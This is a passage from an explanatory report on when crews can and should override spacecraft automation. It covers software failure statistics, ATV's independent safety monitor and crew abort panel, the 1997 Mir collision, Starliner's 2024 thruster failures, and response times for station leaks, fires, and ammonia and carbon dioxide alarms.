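Restarting the computer rarely fixes a wrong output, because the computer runs the same instructions again, often with the same data, and is likely to repeat the mistake. Prokop judged that a restart would have cleared only one of the 47 wrong-output incidents, a rounding error that grew over time in a Patriot missile battery. It would have cleared three of the eight silent failures. In Prokop's judgment, a restart would not have fixed either the Starliner or the Nauka fault.

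The teams collected incidents serious enough for someone to record, so the 85 per cent is not an estimate of how often software fails in each way. If a computer froze, a watchdog restarted it and the flight continued, the event was much less likely to be included. This probably makes wrong outputs look more common than they are, and restarts look less useful. The figures are better evidence about the failures that get past existing safeguards, which are the ones people may have to override.

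The sample also includes only eleven incidents involving crewed spacecraft, counting Starliner's uncrewed test flight. Ten of these were wrong outputs, and none of the eleven killed anyone. Prokop credits a manual response in three of them. Gemini 3's crew partly corrected an error that was making their capsule land short, people restored Apollo 8's computer memory after someone accidentally erased it, and Apollo 10's crew regained control when a wrongly set switch made their lunar lander tumble. Prokop did not study how often people tried to intervene and failed, so these cases don't show how often intervention succeeds.

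Silent failures can still be fatal to a mission when harm follows quickly. In 2019 repeated computer restarts shut down the engine of Beresheet, an uncrewed Israeli lander, during its descent to the Moon, and it crashed. The stopped engine would have been an obvious cue to a crew, but of little use because the lander was already falling towards the surface.

Prokop also found that additional code might have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents, and that it was often missing because nobody had foreseen the situation. This strengthens the case for a manual override as a defence against unforeseen faults. But Prokop judged that 16 per cent of the incidents arose from things the developers could not reasonably have known. In those cases a crew may be just as surprised, and may need longer than usual to understand what is happening.

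Prokop's remedies include manual control, backup software and a separate safety monitor. For thrusters, the monitor could compare the vehicle's measured rotation with the rotation its commands should produce. It should not rely on valve signals alone, because Gemini 8's recorded data showed thruster 8 as on for nearly five minutes when it was producing almost no thrust. Such a monitor could have warned Armstrong and Scott within seconds that something other than Gemini's commands was turning them, but it could not have identified which vehicle was responsible. They would still have had to switch off one set of thrusters and see whether the rotation stopped increasing.

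## Docking with a space station: crew abort buttons, the Mir collision and Starliner in 2024

A thruster that gets stuck on near a space station can spin a spacecraft or drive it into the station. Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship that first flew to the International Space Station in 2008, carried an independent monitor to prevent this, and the station's crew had an abort button. ATV ran on conventional software, and Russia's Progress cargo ships appear to as well.

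### An automatic approach, step by step

A visiting spacecraft closes in on a station in stages and can stop between them. Progress normally does this by itself using Kurs, a radar system that measures its position and speed relative to the station. Zak (2026), in *Progress MS-33*, gives the plan for a flight that arrived on 24 March 2026:

| Planned Moscow time | Distance | Stage |
|---|---|---|
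| 14:33 | 495 km | First of six engine burns that bring the ship to the station |
| 16:01 to 16:08 | 1.6 km to 600 m | The last three burns |
| 16:11 | A few hundred metres | The ship starts to fly around the station to line up with its port |
| 16:30 | About 200 m | After a pause, the final approach begins |
| 16:41:49 | 0 | Contact |

Before the final approach, the ship pauses at a hold point, keeping still relative to the station while people check it. They can extend the wait if something looks wrong. The ship then flies down a funnel-shaped corridor that narrows toward the docking port. If it strays outside, it has to stop or leave.

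Under a reference rule used in the United States, a spacecraft approaching a station should slow down as it gets closer, covering about 0.1 per cent of the remaining distance each second. At 1 km, that is 1 metre per second. At any distance, a ship following this rule would take about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to reach the station if it held its current speed. The rule cannot apply all the way in, because the ship would keep slowing down and never arrive. *Collision in space*, a human-factors analysis of the 1997 accident on the Russian station Mir, calls the rule very conservative and notes that trained operators should manage faster approaches.

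### How ATV divided the job

ATV weighed 20.7 tonnes, enough to damage the station severely. According to ESA's *ATV Jules Verne docked to the ISS*, the agency therefore required the ship to stay safe after two failures, without relying on anyone to take over by hand. The astronauts could only interrupt ATV's approach, not steer it.

ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* describes four commands on the crew's 16-button panel. HOLD stopped ATV and RETREAT backed it away. ESCAPE sent it clear of the station. ABORT did the same through separate software and hardware, as a last resort if ATV's main computers or piloting hardware failed completely.

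The crew's duties grew as ATV came closer. Once it was within 40 to 50 km, its data appeared on their display and they could order it away. From about 250 metres, in the last half hour, they checked its flight by video. Controllers in Toulouse commanded the last few metres of the approach only after the astronauts agreed.

If something failed while ATV was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it, because ground controllers still had time to choose the best response. Closer than that, the crew could send ATV away themselves if it left the corridor or its safety system had a problem.

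No window faced the approaching ship, so the astronauts relied on a camera with two zoom settings and an alignment target on ATV's nose. They also had an independent measurement of distance and closing speed. But they saw only a few readings, mostly about position, while the controllers in Toulouse saw far more of what was happening inside the ship.

ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) shows the astronaut Alexander Gerst checking the last ATV's approach on 12 August 2014 by holding a plastic ruler against the screen. The station's image grows as the ship approaches, so measuring it shows whether the ship is coming too fast. A software fault on the ship could not affect the ruler. The large red abort button was on the panel in front of Gerst.

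The faster protection was ATV's onboard Monitoring and Safing Unit, a computer that ran completely independently of the ones flying the ship. If it detected a critical failure or an unsafe situation, it disconnected the main control system and commanded an escape, according to ESA's *A Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre is initiated and the ATV backs away* (2006). It then pointed the solar panels at the Sun and left the ship in a minimal "survival" mode. The unit had to disconnect the main control system as well as fire the escape thrusters, because a faulty controller could otherwise have kept working against the escape.

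ESA tested the manoeuvre in space before it let the first ATV, *Jules Verne*, approach the station. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that the test began at 08:57 Central European Time on 14 March 2008 and that controllers had confirmation of success shortly after 10:45. The ship later docked normally, so an escape did not have to end the mission. A false alarm therefore does much less harm on a cargo ship than on a rocket, so designers can set tighter limits for the monitor.

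ESA has described the astronauts as an extra layer of safety on top of four others, including the monitor and the flight controllers. But in its description of ATV's first flight, ESA says crew monitoring was a minimal form of remote control, not a safety layer in the design. The second description is the safer basis for a design, because if the other layers are sufficient without the crew, a late button press loses only some of the extra margin.

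### Twenty-eight seconds

A hypothetical case shows why ATV needed the automatic monitor. In normal flight, a cargo ship 20 metres from the port and closing at 0.07 metres per second is 286 seconds from contact, which leaves plenty of time to talk with the ground.

Now suppose that a thruster sticks on and adds 0.02 metres per second to the closing speed every second. The ship covers the distance D when

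D = vt + ½at²,

where v is 0.07 and a is 0.02. With D at 20 metres, t is about 41 seconds, so the fault has removed almost six-sevenths of the time. The ship would hit at 0.9 metres per second, nearly 13 times its normal speed, with more than 160 times the energy.

The crew must act well before then. If they can shut the thruster off and brake equally hard, the distance covered before they act and the distance needed to stop have to fit within 20 metres:

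vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2a = 20.

The answer is about 28 seconds. By then the ship is halfway to the station and moving at 0.63 metres per second, and stopping takes another 32 seconds. The same equations give the limits at shorter distances:

| Distance when the thruster sticks | Contact after | Last moment to act | Speed at contact if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 41 s | 28 s | 0.90 m/s |
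| 10 m | 28 s | 19 s | 0.64 m/s |
| 5 m | 19 s | 12.5 s | 0.45 m/s |
| 1 m | 7 s | 4 s | 0.21 m/s |

These times apply only if the faulty thruster is stopped. If it keeps firing, an equally strong thruster on the other side only cancels its thrust, and the ship coasts into the station at the speed it has already reached. A crew with a separate escape path can avoid this problem without identifying the faulty thruster.

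The illustrative crew from the first docking example, with a median response time of 30 seconds and a spread of 0.5, would act too late 55 per cent of the time at 20 metres. That response time included some diagnosis, whereas a crew that only has to press a red button when the ship looks too fast might have a median of 10 seconds. It would then be late about 2 per cent of the time.

But the crew also has to see the problem. Ten seconds after the thruster sticks, the ship is 1 metre closer than it should be, and the station's image on the screen is about 5 per cent too large. If the image started out 10 centimetres wide, that is a difference of 5 to 6 millimetres. If the crew notices nothing before then, 18 seconds remain and the share of late responses rises to about 12 per cent, even for the quicker crew.

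A monitor that measures speed directly could do much better. If set to act when the closing speed doubled, it would trigger after 3.5 seconds, just in time even at 1 metre. The same calculation helps explain ESA's 20-metre rule. At 250 metres, the fault would leave more than 100 seconds to act, which may be enough to consult the ground, but at 25 metres it would leave only 32 seconds. A crew that reported such a fault and waited for advice would be depending on the monitor, although ESA let the astronauts interrupt the approach at any distance if they thought they were in danger.

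### Mir, June 1997

ATV flew itself while people watched, but in the worst docking accident on Mir a person was flying, and no automatic system could stop him.

Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was flying an uncrewed Progress with TORU, a remote control system with two hand controllers on Mir and a camera on the Progress. Russia had a financial reason to test TORU. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford Kurs, which came from Ukraine. Each Progress used up one Kurs set.

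TORU had worked before, but cosmonauts had taken over within 200 metres of the station. The flight rules required a Progress to abandon the docking if its Kurs failed more than 1 km away. In 1997 mission control wanted to know whether a person could steer from much farther out, so the tests went well beyond the conditions in which TORU had been shown to work.

The first attempt, on 4 March 1997, nearly ended in a collision. Tsibliyev was to take over at 8 km, but the picture from the Progress did not appear on his screen. He broke off the approach, and the crew steered the ship away while watching it through the windows. They guessed that it missed Mir by 30 to 200 metres.

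Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so for the next test they switched Kurs off. This removed the measurements of distance and closing speed. *Collision in space* gives the fullest account of what followed on 25 June:

| Point in the approach | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 km | Tsibliyev takes control; the ship is closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5.0 |
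| During the next 15 minutes or so | He judges speed from the size of Mir's image against a grid on the screen |
| About 250 m, a minute before impact | He realises the ship is too fast and brakes continuously |
| Impact, at about 3 m/s | The ship hits a solar array and the hull of the Spektr module |
| About 11 minutes later | The crew closes the hatch to Spektr |

The crew had a hand-held laser rangefinder, but they could not see the Progress through a window when they needed to. NASA quotes Tsibliyev as saying that Mir looked "very similar to the clouds below it", because the ship was approaching from above with its camera facing the Earth.

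Even a clear picture would have been a poor guide to speed at that range, because apparent size is roughly inversely proportional to distance. Two minutes after the takeover, a ship closing at 6.5 metres per second would have been about 5.2 km away instead of the planned 5.4, and Mir's image would have been only 3 per cent larger than it should have been. The image would have taken nearly eight minutes to double in size for the first time, but under 40 seconds to double between 500 and 250 metres, so its growth became obvious only when little time remained.

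By these figures, Tsibliyev braked roughly 20 seconds too late. To cover 250 metres in a minute and arrive at 3 metres per second, the ship must have started at about 5.3 metres per second and slowed by 0.04 metres per second every second. At that rate it needed about 365 metres to stop. Because the inputs are round numbers, the true delay could be less than 10 seconds or more than a minute. In either case, a distance alarm at 1 km would probably have been early enough.

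Braking too late did not make a collision certain. In simulations after the accident, the ship missed the station with many other final manoeuvres, and also with none at all. Tsibliyev's thruster commands showed no sign that he had tried to break off the docking. He apparently kept trying to save the approach, and without range data he couldn't tell that his corrections were steering the ship into the station. With an escape command that flew a fixed, tested path, he would not have had to work out how to avoid the station himself.

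Investigators disagreed about how much of this was his fault. Ryumin (1997), presenting the findings of Energia, the company that operated Mir, mainly blamed the commander's failure to follow procedures. *Collision in space* lists three immediate causes: the high initial speed, the late recognition and the wrong final manoeuvres. The speed was already high when Tsibliyev took over.

Several conditions behind the other two were also outside his control. His last simulator session had been four months earlier, and Mir had no simulator. Mission control had told him to save propellant, which discouraged early braking. He had gotten two days of rest in four months of fires, leaks and power failures. Russian crews earned bonuses for completing planned tasks, and he had already missed one docking.

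Other cosmonauts who later tried a similar approach in simulators missed the port or hit the station. One braked successfully, reportedly because he partly ignored the instructions. These trials suggest that the task was unreasonable, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear, because in many of them the simulated ship had a badly displaced centre of mass, which made it harder to control than the real one.

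The crew handled the emergency that followed much better. Air was escaping through the punctured hull, and they had about 28 minutes before the pressure would fall so low that they would have to leave. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the ship strike Spektr, so they didn't have to search for the leak. They had to disconnect and cut the cables running through the hatch to Spektr before they could close it, and they finished with about 17 minutes to spare.

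Mir was also spinning without power, and its instruments were off. The American astronaut Michael Foale held his thumb up against the stars in a window to estimate the rate of spin. Controllers in Moscow used his estimate to fire Mir's engines and slow it. People may take minutes to improvise something like this, and in this case they had enough time.

### The same remote control in 2026

Cosmonauts still use TORU as a backup. When Progress MS-33 reached orbit on 22 March 2026, one of its two Kurs antennas failed to deploy. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) reports that two days later Sergey Kud-Sverchkov docked the ship by hand from a panel inside the station.

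The fault was unexpected, but Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, announced the planned takeover within hours of the launch. NASA reported that Kud-Sverchkov completed training on TORU the day before the docking. The ship flew automatically to 200 metres from the station. According to Zak, Kud-Sverchkov tested the remote control at about 16:05 Moscow time, and the crew made it the primary mode at about 16:25. The ship held still for about four minutes before mission control cleared it to continue. Controllers cancelled a second hold at 30 metres and stopped the ship briefly at 3 metres instead. It docked at 16:40:47.

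| | June 1997 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for manual control | Test of TORU at long range | Failed antenna |
| Distance at takeover | 6 km | 200 m |
| Speed | 6.5 m/s at takeover | About 0.3 m/s on average from 200 m |
| Pilot's last practice | Four months earlier | The day before |
| Holds | None reported | At 200 m and 3 m |
| Result | Collision at about 3 m/s | Docking |

Stopping distance does more to explain the difference than the total time available, since both pilots flew for roughly a quarter of an hour. At the braking rate estimated for 1997, a ship moving at 6.5 metres per second needs about 540 metres to stop, while one moving at 0.3 metres per second needs little more than 1 metre. Kud-Sverchkov's ship also approached from above, with the Earth behind the station, but at 200 metres the station appears 30 times as large as at 6 km.

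Russia trains cosmonauts to dock Progress spacecraft manually even when they travel to the station on an American capsule. *Если автоматика подведёт* (Jin, 2026) reports that Sergei Teteryatnikov and Arutyun Kiviryan, of SpaceX's Crew-13 mission, each practised four manual Progress dockings at different ports. The 1997 Mir collision suggests that practice before launch isn't enough by itself, because a crew may need the skill months later.

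### Starliner, June 2024

In the 2026 docking, the automatic guidance had a fault but the thrusters worked. On Starliner's first crewed flight, the fault was in the thrusters, so the crew could do little about it even with excellent manual controls.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off on 5 June 2024 in the Starliner capsule whose software had misread the time on its first test flight in 2019. They flew it by hand for about two hours on launch day. On the day of docking they took manual control for about another hour, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). They were on the V-bar, the line through the station along its direction of travel. A spacecraft at rest on this line shares the station's orbit and tends to stay where it is, so pausing there is safer than in most other positions.

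During the approach, the automatic fault detection shut off five thrusters on the service module. Until some thrusters came back, Starliner could not move forward and "was no longer capable of docking to the ISS". The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes this as the main consequence from NASA's investigation, published on 19 February 2026. The crew also had less control over where the capsule pointed. The vehicle could no longer both move and turn in every direction, which engineers call a loss of six-degree-of-freedom control.

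Hand flying could not restore forward thrust, because the pilot and the autopilot use the same thrusters and too few of them worked in that direction. Wilmore told Fortune (2025) that Starliner had "the most capability" of any available spacecraft, partly because a backup mode connects the hand controllers directly to the thrusters. This comes close to the independent path that NASA's rules describe as most robust, and it goes further than the touchscreen controls for which Crew Dragon needed a waiver. But the backup mode protects against failed computers and bad guidance, not against a propulsion fault like the one during the 2024 approach.

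Turning thrusters back on after the software had shut them off saved Starliner's docking. Troubleshooting during the approach recovered four of the five, according to the investigation's summary (reported in SpaceQ, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff that flight rules were "appropriately challenged" (published in NASASpaceflight, 2026). People therefore had to decide that an automatic protection and some written rules no longer fitted the situation. They could do so partly because a capsule near a station can wait while engineers work on a problem.

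An abort was possible in principle, but the investigators supported the decision not to use it. Backing away for a second attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have worsened the thruster problems and increased the risk to the crew. ATV's designers could treat leaving as the safe response because nobody was on board and the escape system was separate from the one that had failed. Starliner's crew would have left the station in a vehicle whose thrusters were failing for reasons nobody yet understood.

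Isaacman credited the controllers and the crew together, so it is hard to say how much the hand flying helped. The investigators concluded that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns. The most probable causes were oxidiser partly vaporising, Teflon parts swelling out of place in the valves, and the demands that the control system's frequent firing commands placed on the thrusters.

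Wilmore's account a month after the docking sounds far more favourable than the investigation's. He was tempted to give Starliner's handling the best possible grade, and praised it even with five thrusters offline. For the final contact, which was automatic, the capsule had to be within 5 degrees of the right attitude and about 4 inches (10 cm) of the right position, and he said it "came right down the middle". Both accounts can be accurate, because a handling grade measures how precisely a vehicle responds to the pilot's commands, and a capsule can score well even when one more failure would leave it unable to respond.

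NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) lists the criteria as at least $2 million in losses, the loss of a crewed vehicle, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. NASA cited the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost, which Isaacman put at about 100 times the $2 million threshold. It also noted that nobody was hurt and that the mission regained control before docking. The space shuttle disasters were in the same category, but Isaacman stressed that he wasn't comparing them.

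NASA returned the capsule without its crew in September 2024. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module failed too, leaving no spare for one direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed any crew aboard. No manual mode would have helped with that either. Isaacman judged Starliner less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles, although its pilots had more ways to fly it.

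The investigators recommended that spacecraft send thruster data more often so that engineers can detect and resolve faults sooner. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (June 2026) adds that NASA did not use its contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred in simulations. Crews use simulators to learn how a damaged vehicle behaves, and unexplained failures there can hide a fault in either the vehicle or the training.

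Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that the propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026. Starliner's next flight will carry cargo only.

### Flying Orion by hand

Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in April 2026, gave NASA its first chance to see how Orion handles with people at the controls. About three hours into the flight, the crew turned back towards the rocket's upper stage, which had just separated, and used a target on it, about two feet (60 cm) across, to practise flying by hand.

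For about 70 minutes, the astronauts moved Orion towards and away from the stage. Starlust's *Artemis II completes proximity operations demonstration; Orion's perigee raise burn to follow* reports that the pilot, Victor Glover, turned the capsule with one hand controller and moved it with another. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*, the crew completed the test successfully and Orion then backed away with an automatic burn. On 4 April, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew a second, 41-minute test. Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) reports that the test compared two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom and one with three.

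The tests are good evidence that people can fly a fully working Orion near another vehicle. They are much weaker evidence about an emergency, because the crew chose when to take over, nothing had failed and Orion did not dock. Orion's hand controllers send their commands through the flight software, which selects which of 24 thrusters to fire. NASA describes backup switches for flying the capsule if a display or hand controller fails. If the flight software were faulty, these switches would help only if they bypassed it.

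NASA also wanted to check its simulators against the real vehicle. If Orion responds as it does in the simulators, astronauts can use them to practise handling failures that would be too dangerous to rehearse in space. They will need that practice for Artemis III in 2027, when Orion is due to dock in Earth orbit with one or both of the commercial lunar landers. If the joined vehicles start to turn, the crew may have to work out which one is causing the rotation, as the Gemini 8 crew had to.

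## Life support: slow faults, sudden ones, and experiments on people who take over

Life support equipment keeps cabin air breathable, and conventional software runs most of it. When Mir's Spektr module was punctured, the crew had about 28 minutes to seal it off before low pressure would have forced them to leave the station. Other life support failures can do harm within seconds or take days, depending on the fault and on how much air the cabin holds. A leak that is an emergency in a capsule can therefore be a maintenance job on a space station.

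NASA sorts alerts into four classes. An emergency threatens the crew or the mission and typically means fire, rapid loss of pressure or toxic air. A warning requires immediate action, a caution needs attention but not immediately, and an advisory gives routine information. Tom Uhlig, a flight director at the Columbus Control Centre in Germany, describes the space station's emergency alarm as an unpleasant beep with one of three flashing labels: FIRE, ΔP/Δt for a drop in pressure, or ATM for the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide build-up and falling oxygen have no separate label, presumably because a station holds enough air that both develop slowly.

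Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, describe how the station responds to each emergency. The times to harm below are rough estimates:

| Hazard | Time to harm | What is automatic | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin leak | Minutes to months | Alarm, closing vents, stopping fans and gas supply, calculating the time left | Find the leak, close hatches or leave |
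| Fire | Probably minutes | Alarm, stopping fans and oxygen supply, cutting power to an affected equipment rack | Find the fire and put it out |
| Ammonia leak | Probably seconds to minutes | Alarm, stopping air flow between modules | Put on masks, evacuate, close hatches |
| Other toxic release | Depends on the substance | Stopping air flow between modules, but only after someone raises the alarm | Notice it, warn the others, contain it |
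| Carbon dioxide build-up | Hours to days | Continuous removal of the gas | Switch to a spare or repair the equipment |
| Falling oxygen | Hours to days | Normal oxygen supply | Use stored oxygen or repair the equipment |

### Leaks: when to search and when to leave

During a leak, the crew most needs to know the reserve time, the time left before the pressure falls to 490 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). Normal pressure is about 760 mmHg. At 490, some important equipment stops working and the crew risks hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body.

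Air escapes through a hole at a rate proportional to the pressure inside, so the pressure falls more and more slowly. If P is the pressure now and r is the rate at which it is falling, in mmHg per minute,

reserve time = (P / r) × ln(P / 490).

The station's computers do this calculation. Crews also learn to do it with a pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts, because an emergency can cut them off from the computers (Tobias and McMillan, 2023, *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*). When the reserve time falls to 10 minutes, the crew stops searching, retreats to a safe module or capsule and closes the hatch.

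Starting from 760 mmHg, the formula gives these times:

| Initial fall in pressure on the station | Reserve time on the station | Same hole in a cabin with 2% of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg per day | 167 days | 3 days |
| 0.4 mmHg per minute | 14 hours | 17 minutes |
| 0.87 mmHg per minute | 6.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 5 mmHg per minute | 67 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 33 mmHg per minute | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |

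The smallest leak the station's instruments can reliably detect is 2 mmHg per day. NASA calls a leak "fast" starting at 0.4 mmHg per minute and "rapid" starting at 0.87, although even a rapid leak can leave the crew more than six hours. At 33 mmHg per minute, the crew has no time to search for the leak.

The crew searches for a leak by closing off parts of the station to see which one is losing air, and this can shorten the reserve time by more than the minutes spent searching. Suppose the pressure starts to fall at 5 mmHg per minute, and after 20 minutes the crew closes a hatch and is left on the leaking side with half the original volume. Their reserve time drops from 47 minutes to 23, and they have to retreat in 13 because the station's rule keeps 10 minutes in reserve. Mir's crew finished with about 17 minutes to spare, but under that rule they would have had only 7.

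Before searching for a leak, the crew checks that their return capsule is airtight. They never close a hatch between themselves and the capsule, because the pressure difference could hold it shut. Instead, they can stretch thin material across an open hatchway and see which way it bends.

Within 30 seconds of the alarm, the software has to close any valves that vent air overboard. It also turns off the fans, which lets the crew use the panel and perhaps hear the leak. But the original version shut down the units that contained the station's most accurate pressure sensors when the crew needed them. NASA changed the software so that it restarts those units instead.

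Orion, the small cabin in the table, has about 2 per cent of the station's volume and no other module to shelter in. Tobias and McMillan compare 6.5 hours to respond to a leak on the station with less than 10 minutes on Orion. Orion's crew therefore starts putting on spacesuits at once, without looking for the leak. The software adds oxygen as the cabin loses air and can hold the pressure at about 414 mmHg for up to an hour, which gives the crew time for an override that would otherwise take too long. The suits can support them for up to six days, long enough to return from the Moon.

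### Fire and the cost of frequent false alarms

Most of the station's first response to a fire is automatic. In the US section, the software registers a fire only when a smoke detector's reading exceeds its limit three times in a row. It then turns off ventilation and the oxygen supply. Hot air doesn't rise in weightlessness, so without a fan a small fire may soon use up the oxygen around it and go out.

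That doesn't work for an overheating lithium-ion battery, which can supply its own oxygen. The crew has to cool it with a water-mist extinguisher. A fire behind a panel can take time to find. Astronauts push a gas probe through small holes in the panels. They used to search pages of tables to work out which holes to try, but an app now helps them. Portable oxygen masks last only about 7 minutes, but astronauts can connect them to the station's oxygen supply or switch to filter masks.

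According to Chen and colleagues, the automatic fire response started at least 20 times in six years, and every alarm was false. The station has had several incidents with smoke but no fire. Even after 20 false alarms in a row, the true rate of real alarms could be as high as one in seven (at 95 per cent confidence), so that run alone would be a poor reason to ignore the next alarm.

The automation itself caused one false alarm. Astronauts were preparing for a spacewalk in an airlock at reduced pressure when the software wrongly signaled a rapid leak. It let air into the airlock so they could get out, and the rush of air stirred up dust, which set off the smoke detectors. The software now blocks smoke detectors while it responds to a leak.

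False alarms can also damage equipment, because oxygen generators wear out faster if they often shut down suddenly. The crew therefore turns detectors off during dusty work, such as weekly cleaning, and relies on seeing or smelling smoke, so the first sign of a real fire may come later. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, part of its standards for crewed spacecraft, requires periodic reminders of which alerts are off. It also requires a way to start the emergency response by hand without a display, such as a fixed button, in case a person notices a danger that the sensors miss.

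### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Water carries heat from inside the station's US section to heat exchangers, where it passes to ammonia that carries it to radiators outside. If a heat exchanger broke, high-pressure ammonia could burst into the water pipes and from there into the cabin. This is the only toxic release that the station detects automatically. The software infers a leak from a rapid change in pressure and a rising fluid level in the water loop, without measuring ammonia in the air.

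NASA's *Spacecraft Maximum Allowable Concentrations for Airborne Contaminants* (2024) sets a one-hour limit for ammonia of 30 parts per million, at which people may have mild irritation or a headache. About 18 grams of ammonia, evenly mixed, would bring 900 cubic metres of air, roughly the volume of the whole station in 2011, to that level. A broken heat exchanger could release far more into a single module.

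Crews therefore memorise the response, which is to put on masks, leave the US section and close the hatches. They assume that any toxic-air alarm is caused by ammonia unless a crewmate has said otherwise. NASA has no adequate way to remove ammonia from the cabin air, so in a real leak the crew would lose at least the use of the US section.

On 14 January 2015 the alarm went off with six people on board. Scientific American (2015) reported that pressure had risen in the water loop of one of two redundant cooling systems, which could have meant an ammonia leak.

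| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:00 a.m. | The alarm sounds |
| 8:55 a.m. | NASA says it is starting to look like a faulty sensor or computer relay |
| 11:00 a.m. | NASA confirms that there is no hard evidence of a leak |
| 3:05 p.m. | Astronauts in masks reopen the hatch and find no ammonia |

The 8:55 statement appears in SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015) and the 11:00 confirmation in EarthSky (2015). The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) gives the time of the reopening. According to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015), the crew had to take shelter in the Russian section twice.

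Engineers needed almost five hours to suspect a false alarm, and the crew could not check the air for another six. If the leak had been real and the astronauts had stayed, they would have breathed ammonia long before anyone finished the diagnosis. Evacuating first made the diagnosis much less urgent, and an evacuation, unlike an aborted launch, is easy to reverse.

The false ammonia alarm kept six people out of the US section of the space station for about 11 hours, and NASA spent the day turning equipment back on. Kramer (2015), in *Astronauts find no leak in US module of space station*, reported that officials did not think research had suffered. It was the third evacuation for a false ammonia alarm in more than 15 years. If the other two lasted as long, the three together took about a day and a half, which is little time to lose for protection against a leak that could kill the crew.

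False alarms would do more harm if they became frequent enough for people to doubt them. Chen and colleagues attribute several false ammonia responses to biased sensors or data that the computers routed wrongly. In one case, NASA had to disable a sensor until it could be replaced.

### Carbon dioxide and oxygen

According to NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*, an astronaut who exercises gives off 1.04 kg of the gas a day, so four give off about 4.2 kg. If the scrubber, the equipment that removes it, stops working, the pressure of carbon dioxide in the cabin rises each hour by

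rise = (m / M) × R × T / V,

where m is the mass released per hour, M the mass of one mole (0.044 kg), R the gas constant (8.314), T the temperature in kelvin and V the volume of air. At 22°C, four people release about 3.9 moles an hour. In 100 cubic metres this raises the pressure by 97 pascals, or 0.72 mmHg, every hour.

Oxygen falls at a similar rate. Each person uses 0.82 kg a day, which lowers the oxygen pressure in the same cabin by about 0.79 mmHg an hour. The table compares the time for carbon dioxide to rise by 7 mmHg with the time for oxygen to reach the lowest level that NASA considers harmless:

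| Air for four people | Carbon dioxide rises by 7 mmHg | Oxygen reaches the lowest harmless level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 100 m³ | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 900 m³ | 3.6 days | 11 days |

The oxygen figures assume that scrubbers still remove carbon dioxide. They use the limit in NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments*, which finds no sign of harm on Earth when the oxygen pressure in inhaled air falls from the normal 149 mmHg to 127. If both systems fail, carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem.

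NASA limits carbon dioxide to a one-hour average of 3 mmHg. The limit is meant to keep headaches rare, so exceeding it does not mean anyone is about to be injured. Astronauts have reported headaches at 2.8 to 4.5 mmHg, and fatigue and nausea above that. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives the station's typical range as 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, so ordinary levels there can exceed the limit.

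A rise of 7 mmHg from the 3 mmHg limit would bring the cabin's carbon dioxide to 10 mmHg. That is uncomfortable but below the 14.9 mmHg that Apollo 13's crew reached in 1970, after an explosion forced them to use their lunar module as a lifeboat. They could still build an adapter from plastic bags, tape and a suit hose, following instructions from the ground, and the level fell to 1 mmHg. Four people would raise the level from 3 to 14.9 mmHg in about 16 hours in a 100 m³ cabin, or about 100 minutes in a 10 m³ cabin.

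NASA's standard sets no limit for emergencies because missions differ in length and access to medical care, so each programme has to choose its own. NASA also removed carbon dioxide from its list of contaminant limits in 2017 because it now manages the gas according to the expected effects on health and performance. The last moment to act therefore depends partly on how much discomfort and risk a programme will accept.

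The calculation also assumes that fans mix the air. Without them, carbon dioxide can collect around a person while a sensor elsewhere shows a normal level. The automatic response to a fire or leak stops those fans, so a false alarm could create a new, slower hazard if nobody restarts them. Hard exercise also raises a person's carbon dioxide output to about seven times that of ordinary activity.

The crew of Soyuz 23 had much less air. In October 1976 their capsule landed in a freezing lake, and they had to close its ventilation to keep water out. Carbon dioxide had incapacitated the two men by the time rescuers reached them. They were alive but could not have carried out even a simple override.

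An oxygen controller can also supply too much. Adding about 4.3 kg of oxygen to 100 m³ of normal air would raise the oxygen share from 21 to 23.5 per cent, the level at which US workplace rules class air as enriched, mainly because of the fire risk. If a valve stuck open and released 100 grams a minute, the crew would have about 43 minutes to close it before the air reached that level. An oversupply can therefore be far more urgent than a shortage, since four people would take more than a day to use up that much oxygen.

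### Experiments with AutoCAMS

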